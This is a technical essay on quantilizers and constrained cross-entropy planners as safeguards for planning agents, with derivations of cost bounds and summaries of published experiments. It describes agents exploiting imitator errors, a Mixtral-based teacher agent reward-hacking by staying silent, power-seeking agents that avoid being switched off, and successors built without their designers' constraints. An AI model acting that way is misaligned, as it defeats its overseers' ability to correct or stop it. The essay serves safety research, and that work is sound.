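Even a designer who trusts a human operator usually has to sample from a model trained on the operator's records. The model's errors matter most for rare plans, because few records exist to correct them and selection can multiply them. Suppose the operators of the delivery robot never drive across a playground, but the model gives such plans a probability of one in a thousand. The model would look almost perfect in testing. But if the playground is a shortcut, a 0.01-quantilizer would cross it one time in ten.

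A short derivation limits this effect. Let p be the operators' distribution, p̂ the model's, and X the set of plans that the operators never choose. Since p gives X no probability, Jensen's inequality gives

KL(p ‖ p̂) ≥ −ln(1 − p̂(X)) ≥ p̂(X).

A q-quantilizer that uses the model as its base therefore picks a plan in X with probability at most KL(p ‖ p̂)/q. Keeping this bound low requires a very accurate model, because the KL divergence adds up over the steps of a plan. A model with an average divergence of 0.001 nats per step reaches a total of 0.05 after 50 steps. Even if a 0.1-quantilizer chose only once, over whole sequences, the bound would allow it to pick a plan the operators never follow with probability up to 0.5. The designer also can't read the divergence off the training loss, because the loss includes the operators' own unpredictability.

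In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that more data doesn't solve the problem. They study an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about the demonstrator and gives simpler ones more weight.

1. Take any hypothesis about the demonstrator and a simple event that has never happened.
2. Construct a second hypothesis that makes the same predictions until the event, and afterwards predicts near-maximization of the score.
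3. No data from before the event can distinguish the two hypotheses.
4. The program for the second hypothesis is only somewhat longer. Each extra bit halves its weight relative to the first, however much data the imitator has seen.
5. Once the event happens, a planner can therefore maximize the score at a KL divergence from the imitator of no more than that extra length.

New simple events become rarer with experience, but extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

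How much this matters for a quantilizer depends on the extra length. If it is 100 bits, the imitator might give the maximizing behaviour a probability of only about one in 10³⁰. A single choice at q = 0.1 would raise that to one in 10²⁹. But if the quantilizer replans at every step, the limit on how much it can multiply the imitator's probability grows tenfold each time. After 31 steps the limit exceeds 10³⁰, so it no longer rules out maximization.

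Another experiment used Mixtral, an open language model, as the base policy. The agent played a teacher chatting with a student, whose replies Mixtral also wrote, and received reward when those replies had positive sentiment. Training limited the agent's total KL divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats per conversation. The agent learned to say nothing, because the student then tended to say nothing too, and an empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came early, when the agent switched to silence, and staying silent added little more.

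A quantilizer with q of about 1/22,000 also has a divergence of 10 nats. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence, so the agent had probably moved further from human behaviour than from the model. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it chose the untrained model's over the 10-nat agent's 85 per cent of the time. The experiment supports the claim that planners can exploit the probability an imitator assigns to simple behaviour. It doesn't confirm the whole theory, because silence was simple for reasons other than being optimal. The experiment also limited the KL divergence, not the maximum density ratio.

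The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis about the demonstrator gives it. These probabilities sum to less than 1, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If one of the plausible hypotheses describes the demonstrator correctly, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does.

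This would repair the quantilizer's guarantee too. Let v(a) be the pessimistic probability of plan a. The quantilizer goes down the ranking until the pessimistic probabilities add up to q, divides them by q, and asks for help with any remaining probability. It then chooses each plan with probability at most v(a)/q, which is at most p(a)/q. The cost bound therefore holds relative to the real demonstrator, provided that asking for help is harmless.

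Nobody can compute the ideal version, but a designer could approximate it by training several networks separately and taking the lowest probability among them. Cohen and colleagues hesitate to endorse this where catastrophes are possible without a strong argument that the networks cover all the relevant possibilities.

An imitator can also be too narrow to be useful. If it predicts one action with a probability of 99.9 per cent, a 0.1-quantilizer takes that action at least 99 per cent of the time, however the actions are scored. Adding noise to the imitator would give the quantilizer more actions to choose from, but would also move the base distribution away from the behaviour the designer trusts.

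### Proposals trained on selected plans

Many methods also train the proposal policy to favour plans with high scores. *Preferred-Action-Optimized Diffusion Policies for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), for example, draws actions from a cloned policy and then trains the policy on the ones the critic prefers. *Mean Flow Policy Optimization* (2026) lists others that give high-value actions more weight in training or add the critic's value to the training objective. The proposals then depend on the score, and the demonstrators' safety record no longer applies to them.

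Lin and colleagues measured this drift by training three policies from the same starting point and counting the actions that fell outside a region meant to contain 95 per cent of the cloned policy's actions. With cloning alone, 6.8 per cent fell outside. With two methods that also used the critic, 31.3 and 16.8 per cent did, and the critics tended to assign higher values to the actions outside the region than to those inside.

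Copying a planner has a similar effect. Zhou and colleagues trained a fast network to imitate their planner's choices, and it scored 65.1, almost as much as the planner itself. Such a network's proposals already include one round of selection, so if a designer uses it as the base for another planner to get good proposals straight away, the factors multiply. For example, a designer might train a policy to copy the best of four proposals exactly, and do this three times, starting each time from the latest policy. If the designer then quantilizes at q = 0.1, the factor for one choice is 4³ × 10 = 640. Discarding poor demonstrations before training is also selection, and keeping only the best half of the episodes doubles the factor.

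Selection can also distort the critic. When many candidates are equally good, the one with the highest estimate is usually the most overrated. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest-rated of four candidates is overrated by about 1.0 standard deviations on average, and the highest-rated of 32 by about 2.1. If the critic then learns from these inflated values, the error can grow. *Diffusion-based Reinforcement Learning via Q-weighted Variational Policy Optimization* (2024) therefore recommends considering fewer candidates when calculating the critic's training targets than when acting.

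The simplest protection is to train the proposal policy on unselected demonstrations and then freeze it, as Lin and colleagues did. The critic can keep changing without affecting the cost bound for a single choice, because that bound holds however the critic ranks actions. But the planner cannot find good actions that the demonstrators rarely or never took.

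## The view that safety should come from explicit constraints

A quantilizer limits harm without needing a description of the harm. Some researchers consider this the wrong safeguard and would rather tell the agent directly which plans to avoid. Their objections to quantilizers come mostly from AI safety theory. Control engineers have put the explicit approach into practice with versions of CEM that check constraints before comparing scores.

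### Stated criteria instead of a random draw

An aspiration-based agent tries to reach a target, such as a return within a given range, instead of maximizing anything. There are usually many policies that reach the target, and designers want to use this freedom to pick one that does well on explicit safety criteria. Many of the criteria they are studying measure how much power the agent has at each step, for example how many states it could still reach. Counting those states can take too much computation, so the designers are looking for approximations.

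They reject a random choice for two reasons. Unsafe policies may be so common among those that reach the target that a uniform draw would often pick one. Choosing among whole policies may also be intractable in tasks with many steps, unless the agent can choose step by step.

The first reason applies to uniform draws but not to a trusted base distribution. Even if a third of all policies that reach a target are unsafe, careful operators might use an unsafe one in only 1 of 10,000 tasks. A 0.1-quantilizer based on those operators would use one in at most 1 of 1,000. The second reason is harder to answer, because the cost factor can compound when a planner chooses actions step by step.

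An agent with a modest target still needs safety criteria. An agent told to make a few trillion paperclips could still come into conflict with people, who might switch it off before it finished. The designers reply that such an agent should refuse the task, and that a human jury might have to approve the plans of the most powerful systems.

### Power-seeking under most goals

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, argue that many kinds of agent tend to keep their options open, whatever their goal. One of their examples is a Pac-Man who dies if he goes left and can reach a cherry or an apple if he goes right. A maximizer stays alive in four of the six ways of assigning the values 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes.

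If one set of outcomes contains n copies of another, at least n times as many reorderings of any goal favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. An agent that is dead or switched off has few outcomes left, so most goals favour staying active.

The theorem covers quantilizers, agents that choose with exponential weights, and agents that take the best of several random draws. Choosing with exponential weights resembles the selection step of MPPI, and taking the best of several draws resembles that of planners that execute their best sample. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer those planners to a quantilizer.

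The theorem for quantilizers assumes a uniform base distribution. With a uniform base and q = 0.5, Pac-Man survives with probability at least two thirds in four of the six cases. But if the base distribution chooses death 98 per cent of the time, a 0.1-quantilizer dies at least 80 per cent of the time in all six. Similarly, a base distribution based on trusted operators who almost always accept being switched off can make an agent accept it under nearly any goal. An explicit constraint has a similar effect, because it rules out some outcomes regardless of the goal. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that their results do not prove that people will build AI systems that seek power over the world.

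### A maximizer with a few bits of choice

Another objection is that a quantilizer scores about as well as a maximizer that can use only strategies describable in log₂(1/q) bits. For q = 0.001 this is about ten bits. The argument goes in both directions:

1. If the base distribution draws strategies as random computer programs, a strategy that takes n bits to write down has a probability of roughly 2⁻ⁿ. A quantilizer with q slightly below that does at least as well as the best n-bit strategy.
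2. A pseudo-random number generator can produce a fixed list of draws from the base distribution. The first strategy on the list that belongs to the top fraction q probably appears within a few multiples of 1/q places. Writing down its position takes about log₂(1/q) bits, so a maximizer with slightly more bits than that does at least as well as the quantilizer.

On this view, anyone who doubts that limiting a maximizer's output makes it safe should also doubt quantilizers.

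But the equivalence concerns scores, not harm, and it holds only up to a constant number of bits. Twenty extra bits correspond to a q a million times smaller, and so a cost factor a million times larger. The first direction also fails when the base distribution is human behaviour, because a short program may do something careful operators never would.

The safety guarantee depends more on where the options come from than on how many bits it takes to choose among them. If a maximizer picks the best of 1,000 random draws from a trusted base distribution, its expected hidden cost is at most 1,000 times that of the base, the same bound as for a quantilizer with q = 0.001. Picking the best of the 1,000 shortest programs also takes about ten bits, but the expected hidden cost then has no such limit.

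### Turning the dial and building successors

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) see quantilization as a way to optimize a flawed score without optimizing it too hard. If the base distribution's average error is at most c and the designer accepts an average error of r, the designer can set q = c/r.

They object that it is unclear where a trusted distribution comes from, how to estimate c, or how to choose r. They also argue that lowering q seems to improve performance until the agent fails, possibly without warning. In the earlier example with a thousand plans, lowering q from 0.1 to 0.01 raised the expected score, but hidden costs far outweighed the gain. A designer who tuned q by the score would not see those costs.

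The best protection against the temptation to adjust q is to calculate it from c and r in advance and then keep it fixed. Abandoning quantilizers would not remove this temptation, because other planners also have adjustable parameters, including the number of samples, the temperature and the threshold of a constraint.

Demski and Garrabrant's other objection is that nothing in particular leads a quantilizer to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds new agents. As with delegation to a maximizer, the cost bound helps only if the base distribution rarely produces dangerous successors. Constraints can fail in a similar way, since a planner that must never hit a pedestrian could build a successor without that rule, unless the rule also covers what successors do. The problem does not arise for a car's controller whose plans contain only steering and throttle commands.

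### Putting the constraint first in CEM

Engineers often handle constraints by subtracting a penalty from the score, but a high enough score can then outweigh the penalty. *Constrained Cross-Entropy Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wen and Topcu, 2018) keeps the constraint separate from the score. Its method searches for a policy that maximizes an objective while keeping an expected cost below a limit.

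1. Draw a batch of policies from the current distribution, and simulate each one to estimate its objective and its cost.
2. Sort the policies by cost and select the k cheapest as elites.
3. If all k of these are feasible, meaning that they meet the limit, select instead the k feasible policies with the best objective.
4. Refit the distribution to the elites, giving more weight to those with a higher objective, and repeat.

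For example, with 100 policies and k = 10, if only six were feasible, the method would keep the ten with the lowest constraint cost. If 30 were feasible, it would keep the ten best of those.

Wen and Topcu proved that, under technical conditions, the method converges to an equilibrium, which may be only a local optimum. They tested it on a simulated robot that had to find a goal region, with four combinations of objective and constraint and five runs of each. The method found feasible policies in every experiment, even when it started with infeasible ones. Constrained policy optimization, a gradient-based method, needed many more samples or converged to an infeasible policy.

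These results do not show that the robot was safe while it learned. When Wen and Topcu started one experiment with a feasible policy, both methods soon left the feasible region, although theirs returned. The constraints were also lenient. One required that, in at least half of its runs, the robot reach the goal without entering a bad region, so a feasible policy could still fail in up to half of them.

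*Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applies the same selection rule to action sequences and outputs the mean of the final Gaussian. As in the earlier obstacle example, that mean can violate a constraint that every elite sequence satisfies.

### Learning the constraint from violations

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method*, considered a robot that starts with no model of how it moves or of what counts as a violation. Its only information about the constraints is a signal when it violates one. They trained four or five neural networks to predict the robot's movements and a separate classifier to recognize violations.

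1. Draw 500 plans of eight steps each, and predict the outcome of every plan with every network.
2. Average the predicted rewards over the networks, but take the worst predicted cost at each step.
3. Keep the 12 feasible plans with the highest reward, or all the feasible plans if there are fewer than 12. If there are none, keep the 12 with the lowest cost.
4. Refit the Gaussian and repeat, up to about eight times.
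5. Execute the first action of the best plan, and replan.

Taking the worst prediction across the networks makes the planner avoid routes that are safe only if one particular network is right. But if only one sampled plan is feasible, it becomes the only elite, so the refitted Gaussian has no spread and the search ends.

Liu and colleagues tested the planner in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots drive to goals while avoiding hazards and fragile vases. The table gives the number of violations in the first 10,000 training steps, averaged over three runs. The other two planners subtracted a penalty for violations from the score.

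| Task | Robust CEM | CEM with a penalty | Random sampling with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple robot, easier level | 16 | 184 | 169 |
| Simple robot, harder level | 231 | 746 | 601 |
| Car, easier level | 7 | 104 | 139 |
| Car, harder level | 96 | 578 | 509 |

Robust CEM earned slightly less reward. It also had to violate the constraints before it could learn to satisfy them, which is tolerable if the robot might bruise tomatoes but not if it might injure people. Liu and colleagues suggest getting the unsafe data from a simulator or historical records.

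Their experiments also show that the strictness of a constraint can be adjusted. When they lowered the number of violations allowed for two competing learning algorithms, the reward dropped dramatically. A designer under pressure to improve performance would be tempted to raise the limit again.

### Newer versions

*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) points out that the original constrained CEM treats its cost estimates as exact. The paper's planner adjusts the cost limit as it runs, using the costs it currently predicts for trajectories generated by a learned policy.

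The other weakness is that the original method does not specify which constraint to give up when it cannot satisfy them all. *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues, 2026) introduced TierCEM, which applies the constraints one at a time in order of priority. If a constraint would eliminate all the remaining plans, TierCEM keeps the plans that violate it least and ignores the lower-priority constraints.

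In the simplest test, a simulated robot could reach its goal only by leaving its lane or crossing a forbidden region. Wen and Topcu's method violated neither constraint but never reached the goal in 20 runs. TierCEM reached it in all 20 and always violated the lower-priority constraint. CEM with carefully tuned penalties did as well as TierCEM.

TierCEM succeeded because the designers ranked progress towards the goal above both other constraints. When they ranked progress last, TierCEM stood still, as the older method had. If crossing the forbidden region would hurt someone, standing still is the right choice, and the older method's failure to reach the goal is an advantage.

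Errors in the model remain a problem. In a block-pushing task, TierCEM violated the obstacle constraint in 0.5 per cent of steps when it had an exact simulator and ranked obstacles above the lane. With a learned model, it did so in 10.4 per cent of steps. Roldan Sanchez and colleagues conclude that use in safety-critical settings would require appropriate guarantees.

### What a list of constraints leaves out

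A constraint protects only against harms that someone has specified or that the planner has learned to recognize. If the delivery robot's only constraint is to avoid parked cars, a planner that maximizes its score will cross a playground whenever that saves time. If the operators cross playgrounds on one trip in a thousand, a 0.1-quantilizer that chooses once per trip will cross them on at most one in a hundred, even though nobody has listed playgrounds as a hazard.

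Explicit constraints work better than quantilization for known harms that are common in the base distribution. If one in five base plans hits a parked car, a 0.1-quantilizer's bound allows it to hit one every time, but a planner that recognizes and discards every such plan never does.

In practice, the planner will misjudge some plans. Suppose it overlooks 1 per cent of the plans that would hit a car, so that one draw in 500 is a collision that looks feasible. If those plans also score best, a planner that draws 500 plans and executes the best one that looks feasible hits a car 63 per cent of the time. With 5,000 samples it almost always does. If it instead draws 500 plans and picks at random from the 50 best that look feasible, the probability is at most 2 per cent, which neither the feasibility check nor the random choice achieves alone.

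A designer could also try to infer missing constraints from the behaviour of people who respect them. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) takes this approach. It extends Wen and Topcu's method to rank policies by the number of violated constraints, then by total violation, then by reward. Like a quantilizer with a cloned base, this approach depends on how well the demonstrations represent safe behaviour.

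### A bound for elites chosen among feasible plans

The following derivation combines a constraint with the N/k bound. The designer fixes N and k, and the planner runs a single round:

1. Draw N plans from the base distribution and discard those that the constraint rules out.
2. If at least k plans remain, execute one of the k best at random.
3. If only m plans remain, with m below k, execute each with probability 1/k. Use the leftover probability, 1 − m/k, for a default action such as stopping.

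The planner never executes an infeasible draw, and it executes each feasible draw with probability at most 1/k. Adding up the hidden costs of the feasible draws and averaging over batches gives

expected hidden cost ≤ (N/k) × Σ p(a) c(a) over feasible plans + the default's expected contribution.

The sum leaves out every plan the constraint excludes, so it cannot exceed the base distribution's expected hidden cost. If the default is harmless, adding a constraint never weakens the N/k bound and often tightens it. Stopping is usually a harmless default for a delivery robot on a pavement, but not for a car on a motorway.

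The fixed batch size is essential because a planner that keeps drawing until it has N feasible plans effectively uses a different base distribution. If a share f of the original base is feasible, every feasible plan becomes 1/f times as likely before scoring, so the cost factor is N/(k × f). The table applies this to the playground, which one base plan in a thousand crosses and no constraint covers.

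| How the planner chooses | Limit on crossing, half of base plans feasible | Limit on crossing, 1% of base plans feasible |
|---|---|---|
| Random one of the 50 best feasible plans out of 500, or the default | 1% | 1% |
| Random one of the 50 best after drawing until 500 are feasible | 2% | 100% |
| Best feasible plan out of 500 | 50% | 50% |

When only 1 per cent of base plans are feasible, a batch of 500 contains about five feasible plans, so the first planner falls back on the default about 90 per cent of the time. Drawing more plans would make the planner more useful but raise the cost factor. A base distribution with a larger share of feasible plans avoids this trade-off, provided it is also safe in ways the constraints do not cover.

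Wen and Topcu's fallback always keeps k plans, so it also preserves the N/k bound for one round if the planner executes a random elite. However, that elite may violate the constraint. The rule in robust CEM executes the best plan, so its bound is a factor of N. Both methods normally refit and repeat, and after that neither bound holds relative to the original base distribution.

MPPI can include a constraint by giving infeasible plans zero weight, but rescaling the remaining weights to sum to 1 has the same effect as drawing until enough plans are feasible. In a large batch, this raises the limit on the cost factor from exp(R/λ) to about exp(R/λ)/f. To avoid this, the planner can cap each weight at w and give the default action any weight it cannot place on feasible plans. If the planner executes one plan drawn with these weights, the cost factor is at most N × w, plus any harm the default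 action does.
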